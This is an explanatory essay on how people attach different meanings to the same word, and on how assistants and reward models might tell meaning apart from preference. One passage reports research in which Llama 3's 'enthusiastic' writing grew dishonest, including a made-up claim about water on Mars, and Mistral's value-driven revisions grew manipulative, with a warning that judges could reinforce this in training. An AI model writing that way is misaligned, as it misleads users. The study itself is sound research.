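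Other differences do change what a word covers. Duan and Lupyan describe a study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad of a question from an American survey on tobacco: "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" About half the people counted only puffs they had inhaled, and the other half counted all puffs. About 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% counted a cigarette after a single puff. People also disagreed about whether clove or marijuana cigarettes qualified. Across 37 concepts studied this way, only 51% of people accepted the majority's interpretation.

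Two people with the same smoking history could therefore give opposite answers, and the survey would record them as a smoker and a non-smoker. "Formal" is more like "smoked" than like "penguin", because Ana and Ben would sort the same pile of letters differently.

It is hard to predict which words vary most in meaning from person to person. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) analysed more than 720,000 responses in which people wrote the first three words that came to mind for one of 7,619 nouns. Responses to concrete nouns were slightly more alike than responses to abstract ones, but the correlation was only 0.17, so concreteness explains less than 3% of the variation. Word associations are also an indirect measure of meaning. A designer could not use concreteness alone to decide which words need personal entries.

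### Cartoon faces and borderline cases

Some disagreements come from cases that everyone finds hard. Ana and Ben may disagree about whether an otherwise stiff letter with one contraction is formal simply because it is a borderline case for both of them. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate such disagreements from those that come from real differences in concept.

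They used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the curve of the mouth and the shape of the eyebrows. In the first experiment, 253 people worked in chains. Each person moved a slider to change one feature of a face, and the next person in the chain changed another. Some chains tried to make the face as happy as possible, some as sad, and some as hard to classify. In the second experiment, 684 new people rated 1,028 of the resulting faces for happiness, sadness and four other emotions.

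People disagreed more about the borderline faces when rating whether the emotion was positive or negative overall. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.88 for these faces, compared with 0.72 for the happy faces and 0.71 for the sad ones. One would expect this if people share a concept but differ about unclear cases.

Surprisingly, people disagreed more about how happy the happy faces were than about how happy the borderline ones were. They agreed more about labels that obviously didn't fit, such as "sad" for a happy face. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not than on what it is.

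They take the disagreement over clear cases as evidence that people have different concepts of happiness. But the disagreement shrank as the faces' average happiness rose, so some of it may have come from faces that the chains had not made very happy. They also report no repeat ratings of the same face by the same person. Only repeat ratings could show whether each person's answers were steady, as they should be if people hold different concepts, or wavered, as they should if the faces were borderline cases.

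An assistant could use the same check. If Ana rejects a letter today and approves it next week, the letter is probably borderline for her, so the assistant should learn little from either verdict and take a second look at the letter. If she and Ben give opposite verdicts and both repeat them, they are applying different standards. They may mean different things by the word or want different things, so the assistant should ask them what they mean by it.

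### When "enthusiastic" comes out as "dishonest"

Language models have their own patterns of word use too. Durstewitz also asked one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for its associations with 25 sensitive words, 20 times each. For 22 of the words, its answers were closer to a typical person's than people's answers were to each other. People's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's.

That pattern is typical of an average. An assistant that always takes "short" to mean 150 words is also closer to most users than they are to one another, but it still gets the unusual users wrong. The low variation is less surprising, since Durstewitz compared repeated answers from a single model with answers from a large crowd.

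Even if a model associates words much as people do, it may not do what they expect when they use a word in a request. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces a method for finding these mismatches, called TED (thesaurus error detector). TED compares how a phrase changes a model's output with how people think it should.

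TED begins with a plain request, such as "write an article about cats", and a version with an added word, such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats". The model answers the second version. TED then calculates how the model's internal representation of the plain request would have to shift to make that enthusiastic answer more likely:

$$e(w) = \nabla_{e(x)} \log p(o_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the plain request, $e(x)$ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent part of it, and $o_w$ is the answer to the request with the word $w$ added. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. TED averages this direction over 100 requests to get one direction per word. The more closely the directions for two words align, the more similar the words' effects on the model.

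Next, human annotators judge pairs of words, such as whether they would expect a text to become more "dishonest" when someone asks for it to be "enthusiastic". Jones and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. A clash occurs when the model treats two words as similar and people expect the opposite, or the reverse. Finally, another model, GPT-4, compares real outputs written with and without the word to check whether the predicted effect appears.

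The table shows how often it did for unwanted side effects, averaged over the pairs Jones and colleagues tested. For comparison, they also tested pairs that people thought should not go together, without using TED's analysis of the model.

| Task and model | Pairs flagged by TED | Comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to order, Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing to order, Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 36.6% |
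| Editing its own answers, Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 43.2% |
| Editing its own answers, Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 44.0% |

When Jones and colleagues asked Llama 3 for "enthusiastic" pieces, GPT-4 rated them more dishonest than the plain versions 97% of the time. In one enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope, Llama 3 wrote that it had found water vapour on Mars, which could be a sign of life. Requests for "playful" writing produced more harmful results in 95% of cases, and Mistral's "witty" pieces were more disrespectful in 98%. The opposite failure, in which a word doesn't have an effect that people expect, was rarer, occurring about 28% to 30% of the time for the pairs that TED flagged in the writing task.

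The 97% is the share of comparisons in which the enthusiastic piece seemed more dishonest, and many of those pieces may have contained only mild exaggeration. The pairs are also the worst the method could find, so they are weak evidence about typical requests. GPT-4 found the unwanted effect in 37% to 48% of the comparison pairs, which suggests it detects such effects rather readily, so the gap between the columns, 27 to 42 percentage points, is a better measure of what TED adds. Both models are small and old, and current ones may behave differently.

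Even so, the editing task shows how a mismatch could enter a reward. Some developers have a model revise its answers to fit written principles and then train it on the revisions. When Mistral revised its answers to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, the revised answers were more manipulative in 85% of cases. If the judge also links enthusiasm with exaggeration, it may rate the exaggerated article as more enthusiastic, and training will reinforce the exaggeration. Judges can also differ, as He and colleagues found when several models applied the same written principles.

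### "A serious possibility"

People have made comparable mistakes with each other, sometimes with much more at stake than a letter. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that someone asked him what the phrase meant.

Kent, who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, who had asked the question, and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had produced the estimate. The lowest odds any of them gave were about 20 to 80, and the highest were about 80 to 20.

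About twenty experts had worked on the draft, and the board and a senior committee had reviewed it. They all approved the sentence containing "serious possibility", so nobody noticed that they understood the phrase differently. Kent says he was more shaken by the board members' failure to communicate with each other than by their failure to communicate with readers. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and he wondered how many earlier agreements had hidden similar differences.

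Policymakers who needed to know the chance of a war received a sentence that could mean anything from unlikely to probable, though Kent doesn't describe any decision that went wrong as a result. Asking for a number in one informal conversation was enough to expose the problem.

Kent and his readers meant different things by the phrase, since they attached different odds to the same words. The evidence about the board is less clear. Its members may also have meant different things by the phrase, or they may have agreed that it was vague and disagreed about the chance of an attack. To tell which, Kent would have had to ask what odds the phrase could cover as well as what odds each member had in mind.

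Kent and a colleague later drew up a table that tied words to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues thought the table gave language a false precision, and others ignored it. Even analysts who liked exact terms disagreed about them. The people who interpreted aerial photographs used "possible" roughly where Kent would have said "probable". A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

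### What three psychiatrists meant by "boundaries"

A shared written definition doesn't always help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly the answer conveyed the limits of a chatbot.

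One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A gave them if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4.

The psychiatrists had good reason to think they agreed. They had the same written description of each score and had spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated the answers separately. C was surprised that so few answers contained the reminder, but apparently took this as a fact about the chatbots rather than a sign that the other raters might want something else.

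No patient was involved, so the harm was to the data. If a developer averages A's 4 and C's 2, the reward model learns that the answer deserves a 3, which neither psychiatrist believes, and learns nothing about the feature they disagreed on. Asking the raters beforehand whether a good answer must say that it comes from an AI would have revealed the difference. Jafari and colleagues instead found it by comparing the scores and interviewing the raters.

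On this quality, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was −0.203, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that some raters scored high when others scored low, but a rater who gives almost everything a 2 cannot be following that pattern. A steady gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative, because alpha compares pairs of scores for the same answer, which always come from different people, with pairs picked at random, which sometimes come from the same person.

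The scores and interviews together are good evidence that A and C judged "boundaries" by different standards. Expert B may have understood the word in yet another way, since B's scores for boundaries and empathy were closely correlated (0.90, compared with 0.40 for A). But A and C disagreed about more than the word. C wanted the reminder because a chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to for help. Jafari and colleagues call this a disagreement about what AI should do in mental health care, and each expert's reading of "boundaries" followed from their view on that.

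The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention disorders. They may have meant different things by "harm", or they may have shared a meaning and differed in how much risk they would accept. Jafari and colleagues favour the second explanation.

### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

Members of a group sometimes use an old slur among themselves as a friendly or neutral name that signals belonging, while outsiders use it as an insult. A filter that looks only at the word will treat both meanings as insults. Rebecca Dorn and colleagues tested this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). They used 109 templates to build texts in which writers used anti-LGBTQ+ slurs without hostility, and asked gender-queer annotators to judge how harmful each text was, depending on who had written it.

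Writers and developers can easily miss such errors, because the filter gives a score without an explanation and works when a developer tests it on real insults. The errors hurt the people the filter is supposed to protect, since it flags their ordinary conversation as abuse. Large language models did worst on texts that appeared to come from a member of the targeted group. Their F1 score, which is 1 when a system finds all the harmful texts and flags no others, was at most 0.24.

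In this case, judgements from people who use the words exposed the problem. Information about the writer can also help. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that raters were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when they knew about the dialect.

The evidence for two meanings is strong when annotators from the group a slur targets judge it differently depending on who says it. The evidence is weaker when a study finds only that people from different backgrounds disagree. Jafari and colleagues mention the DICES dataset, in which demographic factors predicted disagreement about whether a reply was safe. The raters may have understood the replies differently, or understood them the same way and objected to different things.

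### "Priority" on Avianca flight 52

The role of meaning is least certain in the deadliest case. On 25 January 1990, bad weather had kept a Boeing 707 from Colombia circling for more than an hour as it waited to land at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York. According to the NTSB's official accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the first officer told a controller at about 8.45 p.m., "I think we need priority". He soon added that the plane no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, its alternate airport.

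To the controllers, "priority" was a request for help that didn't require any specific response. They said they would have reacted immediately to "emergency", "Mayday" or "Pan, Pan, Pan". The crew may have thought "priority" meant the same as "emergency". Another Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had got this impression from their training at Boeing, and Boeing's bulletins told pilots with very little fuel to request "priority handling".

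What happened next seemed to confirm both interpretations. Within minutes, a controller cleared the plane to leave its holding pattern and head for Kennedy, and the controllers thought they had granted the request. The plane was getting routine treatment, including a full circle to keep it apart from other traffic, but more than 20 minutes after the clearance a crew member said in the cockpit, "They are giving us priority." The controller who arranged the handover had missed the remark about Boston and didn't pass on the request for priority, so the next controllers knew nothing about a fuel problem.

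The plane missed its first attempt to land, ran out of fuel and crashed about 16 miles from the airport. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. Asking how many minutes of fuel remained would probably have exposed the danger. The NTSB recommended a shared glossary, and suggested defining "emergency low fuel" to mean that the tanks would be dry in 20 minutes.

The first officer's last requests support the idea that he took "priority" and "emergency" as equivalent. After two engines had failed, he told the controller, "we need priority please", although the captain had twice told him to say that they had an emergency and he had answered that he already had. He may have thought that "priority" was enough to report an emergency, or that "we're running out of fuel" was. Investigators also asked whether pilots avoid the word "emergency" because they fear penalties or paperwork. When a controller asked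 whether a long route back to the runway was fine for the plane's fuel, the first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much".

The NTSB says it is unknown whether the crew believed their messages had conveyed an emergency. It gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to manage the fuel and to communicate the emergency. It lists the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel and poor air traffic management as contributing factors. Fatigue, stress and a sudden change in the wind also played a part. Different meanings of "priority" fit the record well, but so do several other explanations, and more than one may be true.

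### Why a shared word can make things worse

When two people use the same word in different senses, they can miss a difference that separate words would have revealed. If the first officer had used an unfamiliar word, the controller would probably have asked what he meant. Both knew the word "priority", so neither had a reason to ask. Kent's colleagues had the same trouble with a phrase they had all approved.

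Lexical entrainment, the tendency of speakers to adopt each other's words, makes it more likely that one word will hide two meanings when someone uses a writing assistant. Suppose Ana used to ask for "proper" letters, but her assistant kept describing its drafts as "formal", and eventually she started saying "formal" too. Her switch makes the conversation smoother, but it is only weak evidence that she has accepted the assistant's meaning along with its word. The word "proper" might have prompted the assistant to ask what she wanted, but nothing prompts that question once she says "formal".

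The arithmetic shows how little the assistant should conclude. Suppose it uses Ben's meaning, on which a formal letter is long and has no contractions, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that Ana shares this meaning. People who share a meaning adopt the word 90% of the time, and people who don't share it still adopt the word 80% of the time, out of habit or politeness. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ana shares the meaning after she adopts the word is

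$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.72$$

Her use of the word has moved the estimate by only 2 percentage points. The danger grows if the assistant counts every later use as new evidence. After 20 uses of "formal", the same calculation would put the probability at 96%, although she chose the word only once and then kept using it.

One well-chosen case is far more informative, as it was with the speakers who said "probably". The assistant could show Ana a short letter without contractions and ask whether it is formal. Suppose someone with Ben's meaning would say yes 10% of the time, and someone with Ana's narrower meaning 90%. If Ana says yes, the probability that she shares Ben's meaning drops from 70% to about 21%.

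The overconfidence that Marti and colleagues found is another reason not to treat silence as agreement, because a user who assumes most people share her meaning of a word sees no need to explain it.

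## Can a learner tell a difference in meaning from a difference in preference?

Suppose an assistant notices that Ben approves long letters whenever he asks for formal ones. Length may be part of what Ben means by "formal", or he may mean only "no contractions" and also like long letters of every kind. The assistant has to work out which of Ben's corrections are about the meaning of "formal", whether it keeps a shared meaning, a private one or something in between.

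### Two explanations of Ben's letters

Let $c$ be 1 if a letter has no contractions and 0 if it has some, and let $l$ be 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short. Ben's reward for a letter then has two parts:

$$R = w\,(m_c c + m_l l) + (p_c c + p_l l)$$

The numbers $m_c$ and $m_l$ describe which features he means by "formal". The weight $w$ is how much formality he is asking for, and $p_c$ and $p_l$ are what he likes in any letter, formal or not.

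In the first explanation, "formal" means both features and Ben has no other preferences, so his reward for a formal letter is $c + l$. In the second, "formal" means only $c$, but he separately likes length, so his reward is again $c + l$. Each letter gets the same score under both explanations, so both predict the same choice probabilities.

Then Ben writes to a friend and asks for something "less formal". Suppose this changes $w$ from 1 to −1 and leaves his other preferences alone. The reward becomes $-c - l$ on the first explanation and $-c + l$ on the second:

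| Letter | "Formal", either explanation | "Less formal", length is part of the meaning | "Less formal", length is a separate preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contractions, long | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| No contractions, short | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Contractions, long | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Contractions, short | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that uses the first explanation will write a short letter, and one that uses the second will write a long letter, both with contractions. One of them will be wrong, although neither had made a mistake until then.

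More generally, Ben's choices among formal letters determine only the total weight on each feature, which for length is $w m_l + p_l$. Without separate preferences, this is the product of meaning and weight. Any split of the total between meaning and preference fits his choices equally well, including an even split for length.

### More of the same choices don't help

Developers who build personal reward models have run into a version of this problem. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives each user a list of weights $\lambda$ and multiplies it by a list of features $\phi$ that all users share. The model learns both lists from people's choices. But for any invertible matrix $A$,

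$$\lambda^{\top}\phi = (\lambda^{\top}A^{-1})(A\phi)$$

so a different set of features, with the weights changed to match, produces exactly the same rewards. In Ben's case, the features $(c,\ l)$ with weights $(1,\ 1)$ give the same total as the features $(c + l,\ l)$ with weights $(1,\ 0)$. Data from other users don't remove the ambiguity, because the same matrix works for everyone at once.

The method reduces the resulting instability in training by penalising large user weights. The penalty favours the second of those two descriptions of Ben because the squares of its weights add up to 1 instead of 2, regardless of what Ben means by "formal".

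Other systems avoid the question by assuming that word meanings are shared. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes recent personal reward models as sharing features for styles such as conciseness or formality and personalizing only the weights. Such a model has to treat any difference between Ana and Ben as a difference in preference. It may predict their choices very well and still write the wrong letter to Ben's friend.

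Stronger assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers experts who share a single reward but differ in how faithfully their choices follow it. Each expert has one trust number, which is negative if the expert tends to choose the worse option. The choices depend only on trust multiplied by the difference in reward, so reversing the signs of the reward and every trust number leaves the choices unchanged. Under suitable conditions, the comparisons determine everything except that sign and the reward scale's zero point and unit. This result requires everyone to have the same reward, which a designer can't assume about Ana and Ben.

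The learner also can't settle the question by picking the simplest explanation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a related problem, in which a learner watches someone's behaviour and tries to separate what the person wants from how well they plan. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the learner can't tell which combination of wants and planning ability is right from behaviour alone, however many situations it observes, even if it favours simple explanations. It needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour.

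Ben is easier to understand than that chess player because he can answer questions, and a different kind of answer can settle what more comparisons can't. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons between replies can't determine both a reply's average reward and the spread around it, but can if people also judge whether each reply reaches two fixed levels of quality.

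### Wavering, steady disagreement and no opinion

Before asking whether a disagreement is about meaning or preference, a developer has to know that it isn't noise. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which kinds of feedback can show this.

They suppose that many people compare the same two replies. Each answer is +1 if the person prefers the first reply, −1 if they prefer the second, and 0 if they prefer neither, for example because the replies seem equal or impossible to compare. Three quantities describe the group. The aggregate preference, $\mu$, is the average answer. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is how much long-run average answers vary between people. The share of 0 answers is $\alpha$.

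Most preference data come from people who have to pick one reply and whose names the developer never sees. If those with no answer toss a coin, the chance that a label favours the first reply is

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula, so very different groups can produce the same data:

| The group | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Labels for the first reply |
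|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers from day to day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half always pick the first reply, half always the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Nobody prefers either reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

A developer should average out the first group's answers, serve the two halves of the second group differently, and ask the third group a better question. Developers can never tell which of the three groups they are dealing with by collecting more labels of the same kind.

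An option to abstain reveals $\alpha$ directly. To find $\tau$, the developer has to ask the same people again. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be how often two different people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ how often one person gives two different answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

People who merely waver disagree with themselves as often as with each other, so only steady differences contribute to the gap. Suppose two people disagree 40% of the time and one person disagrees with himself 15% of the time. The gap is 0.25, so $\tau$ is 0.5. If people disagreed with each other just as often but were perfectly consistent themselves, $\tau$ would reach its maximum of 0.8. About five-eighths of the variation in the labels is therefore steady, and the rest is wavering or guessing.

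Real people can be much less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random pairs of people can disagree on a two-way choice at most half the time, and even at that rate $\tau$ would have averaged only 0.36. When people had first called a reply "slightly" better, they chose it again just 58.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

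The formula also assumes that a second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember and repeat their first answer will look more consistent than they are, which inflates $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on data generated from their own model, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how annotators behave. In one test, forced choices alone identified the right response to disagreement about as well as guessing, while forced choices combined with repeats and abstentions did so reliably. The tests used at most 64 repeated pairs per question, but with the same settings and 95% confidence, the theorem's guarantee requires about 9,000 for even a single question.

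Ben's case also shows a limit that better data can't remove. If he and Ana both repeat their opposite verdicts for months, $\tau$ is high under either explanation of his letters. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may come from lasting values, different standards of evaluation or different readings of the task. A developer can use their method to decide to personalise, but not to decide whether to personalise the meaning or the weight.

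### What annotators disagree about

Evidence from real preference data has the same gap. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several people had compared each pair of chatbot replies. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, annotators favoured different replies in 39% of cases, not counting those in which everyone's preference was slight. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

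| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the reply assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors and made-up statements | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

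Two rarer categories, also related to refusals, each account for 5% or less. Even the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6 when three of them labelled new examples separately.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' leanings and not from their mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat the minority's labels as noise. But only one row is clearly about interpretation. When someone told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one reply described itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt, and both reflect reasonable readings of the instruction.

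The largest category of disagreement could reflect a difference in either meaning or preference. In one disputed pair from MultiPref, one reply to a question about gold and silver necklaces had 356 words and the other had 53. HelpSteer2 also has disputes over length, and its annotators scored each reply for overall helpfulness. Someone who gave the shorter reply a higher score may think a helpful reply is a brief one, or may agree that the longer reply is more helpful but not want to read it. The category records how the replies differed, but not why each annotator chose one.

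Many other datasets don't allow even this much analysis. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out that major public preference datasets have either a single annotator for each item or one merged label. They ask developers to release every annotator's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers have now done. Separate labels would show how often people disagree, but developers would still need repeated judgements to measure how much of that disagreement is stable.

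### A walker who missed the shortcut

A learner that can't observe meaning and preference separately can still consider both when it explains what someone does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gave an early mathematical treatment of this idea. It studied people's simplified views of a task rather than their words, but the structure is similar.

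One of their examples is a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows about bike lanes may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. A better observer considers that the pedestrian may not have noticed the lane. In the formula, $R$ is what the person wants, $\tilde{T}$ is how they think the world works and $\zeta$ is what they do:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

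A standard learner leaves out $\tilde{T}$ and assumes that the person sees the task as it really is. Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse such a learner can do. The limit grows with the difference between the real task and the person's view of it. It also grows with how far ahead the learner looks, through the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step from now compared with the same reward now. The factor is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The limit describes the worst case, so most errors will be far smaller.

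One test used simulated mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Large blocks stood in the way, but some had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred pink but didn't realise the notches were open. In the first maze it could reach pink without them, and it did. In the other two it thought pink was out of reach and went to yellow. From these three trips, the standard learner confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow. A learner that also considered whether the walker had misunderstood the notches correctly inferred a preference for pink.

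Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal, and in the hard one 70% did. People's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with the standard one's, though four scenarios are very few for a correlation. Participants also read in the instructions that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if it seemed accessible. So the experiment shows that people can allow for overlooked notches once they know walkers might miss them, but not that they would think of this themselves.

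The joint learner also had a lot of help. The researchers had specified that overlooking the notches was the only mistake to consider, and the first maze separated the two explanations by putting pink within reach. Without that maze, the walker would have gone to yellow every time, just as Ben chose a long letter every time. A joint model can keep both explanations open, but to tell them apart it still needs a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

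The maze case also introduces a third explanation, which is that the walker had a false belief. Similarly, the user who approves spelt in gluten-free recipes wrongly believes that spelt contains no gluten. A learner that considers only meaning and preference will misclassify that mistake as one or the other.

### Asking whether the word applies

The most direct test is to ask Ben whether each sample letter is formal and whether he likes it. The useful sample is a short letter without contractions. If he calls it formal but doesn't like it, length is a preference, but if he says it isn't formal, length is part of what he means by "formal".

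Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did something similar with 21 language models acting as judges. The models compared about 50,000 pairs of replies, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which reply had more of an attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all of them found the same plan more specific. The judges also gave the attributes different weights, and each judge's weights were stable across the two halves of the data.

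A small human study had a similar result. On 21 pairs chosen because models had disagreed about them, seven people agreed 57.6% of the time on which reply was better overall and 92.8% of the time on attributes. These results suggest that many disagreements about which reply is better come from different priorities rather than different meanings of words like "specific".

However, Cao and colleagues asked which of two replies had more of an attribute, which is an easier question than whether the word applies. Lahiri and Lu's two raters broadly agreed about which sentences were more formal but used very different thresholds for calling a sentence formal, a difference that a comparison would have hidden. The averages also exclude answers that changed when the two replies swapped places, and they hide lower agreement in some hard cases. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66%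 of the time about which final answer was more correct and 64% about which reply was more accurate.

Sorting also fails if people can't keep the two questions apart. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites psychological research, some of it a century old, showing that an overall impression can affect people's ratings of specific qualities. Ben may call a long letter formal because he likes it.

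Survey researchers have long used a similar test to find out what people mean by "good health". They ask everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary patients, called anchoring vignettes, and use the answers to adjust people's ratings of their own health. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* says this method assumes that everyone takes a description to show the same level of health, and that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to the imaginary patients. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that neither held between countries. Ben might break the second assumption too, by judging a stranger's sample letter more strictly than his own.

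No finite set of examples fully determines a word's meaning. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) recall an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist sees fits all three. A letter-writing assistant can ignore differences in meaning that no letter could reveal. But if all its examples of formal letters are both polite and free of jokes, they won't show which of these Ben requires.

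### Asking for the opposite

The assistant could instead wait for Ben to ask for something "less formal", or offer him a long and a short version when he does. Requests in the other direction are informative because they change $w$, and only the features that are part of the word's meaning should change with $w$.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that people's requests for a specific change help predict how they rate replies. They analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people had given to chatbot replies, along with written comments. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. People who asked for longer answers gave it more weight. But the importance people attached to seven broad qualities, including creativity and factuality, didn't predict how they weighted length.

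The same study shows how easily a learner can mistake a difference in meaning for one in preference. The researchers first measured each quality with a formula computed from the reply's text. By this measure, people who said a quality mattered to them didn't reward it any more than others did, as if they had misreported their preferences. When the researchers instead used other participants' perceptions of each chatbot, people's stated priorities did match their ratings. The formulas had apparently not captured what people meant by the words. This conclusion is tentative because the second measure describes chatbots on average and may partly reflect their general quality.

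Contrasting requests work only if Ben's other preferences stay the same, as assumed in the table of four letters. Someone who asks for a less formal letter is often writing to a different person. Ben may want a short one because his friend is busy, even if length has nothing to do with what he means by "formal". The assistant would then wrongly conclude that length is part of what Ben means by the word. It should compare requests with the same recipient and purpose, but such pairs may rarely come up naturally.

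The learner could also ask Ben how he reacts to "formal but short". If length is part of what he means by "formal", the phrase should seem almost contradictory to him. But people interpret what they hear charitably, so he may take it to mean "as formal as a short letter can be".

### Banning the word

Philosophers test whether a dispute is only about words by checking whether any disagreement remains once the different meanings are clear. In an example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. The argument ends once everyone sees that the answer depends on which meaning is used, so it was only about words.

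David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* turns this into a procedure called the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state part of their original disagreement without it. If they can, the dispute wasn't only about the word; otherwise, it probably was. They can also replace the word with two new ones, one for each side's definition, and see whether they disagree about either. The method doesn't require a perfect definition, which is helpful because most people couldn't give one for "formal".

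Suppose Ana says that a short letter without contractions is formal and Ben says that it isn't. When they stop using the word "formal", they agree that the letter has no contractions and is 90 words long, so their argument about whether it is formal was verbal. But they may still disagree about whether to send it, perhaps because Ben generally prefers longer writing. Chalmers calls such mixed cases partly verbal disputes.

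Banning the word "formal" also doesn't settle by itself which explanation of Ben's letters is right. If the assistant asks him to describe the letter he wants without the word, he will ask for a long one with no contractions under either explanation. The assistant also has to ask about other letters. For example, it could call letters without contractions "formal-1" and long letters without contractions "formal-2", then ask whether he wants length in letters that are neither, which are the ones with contractions.

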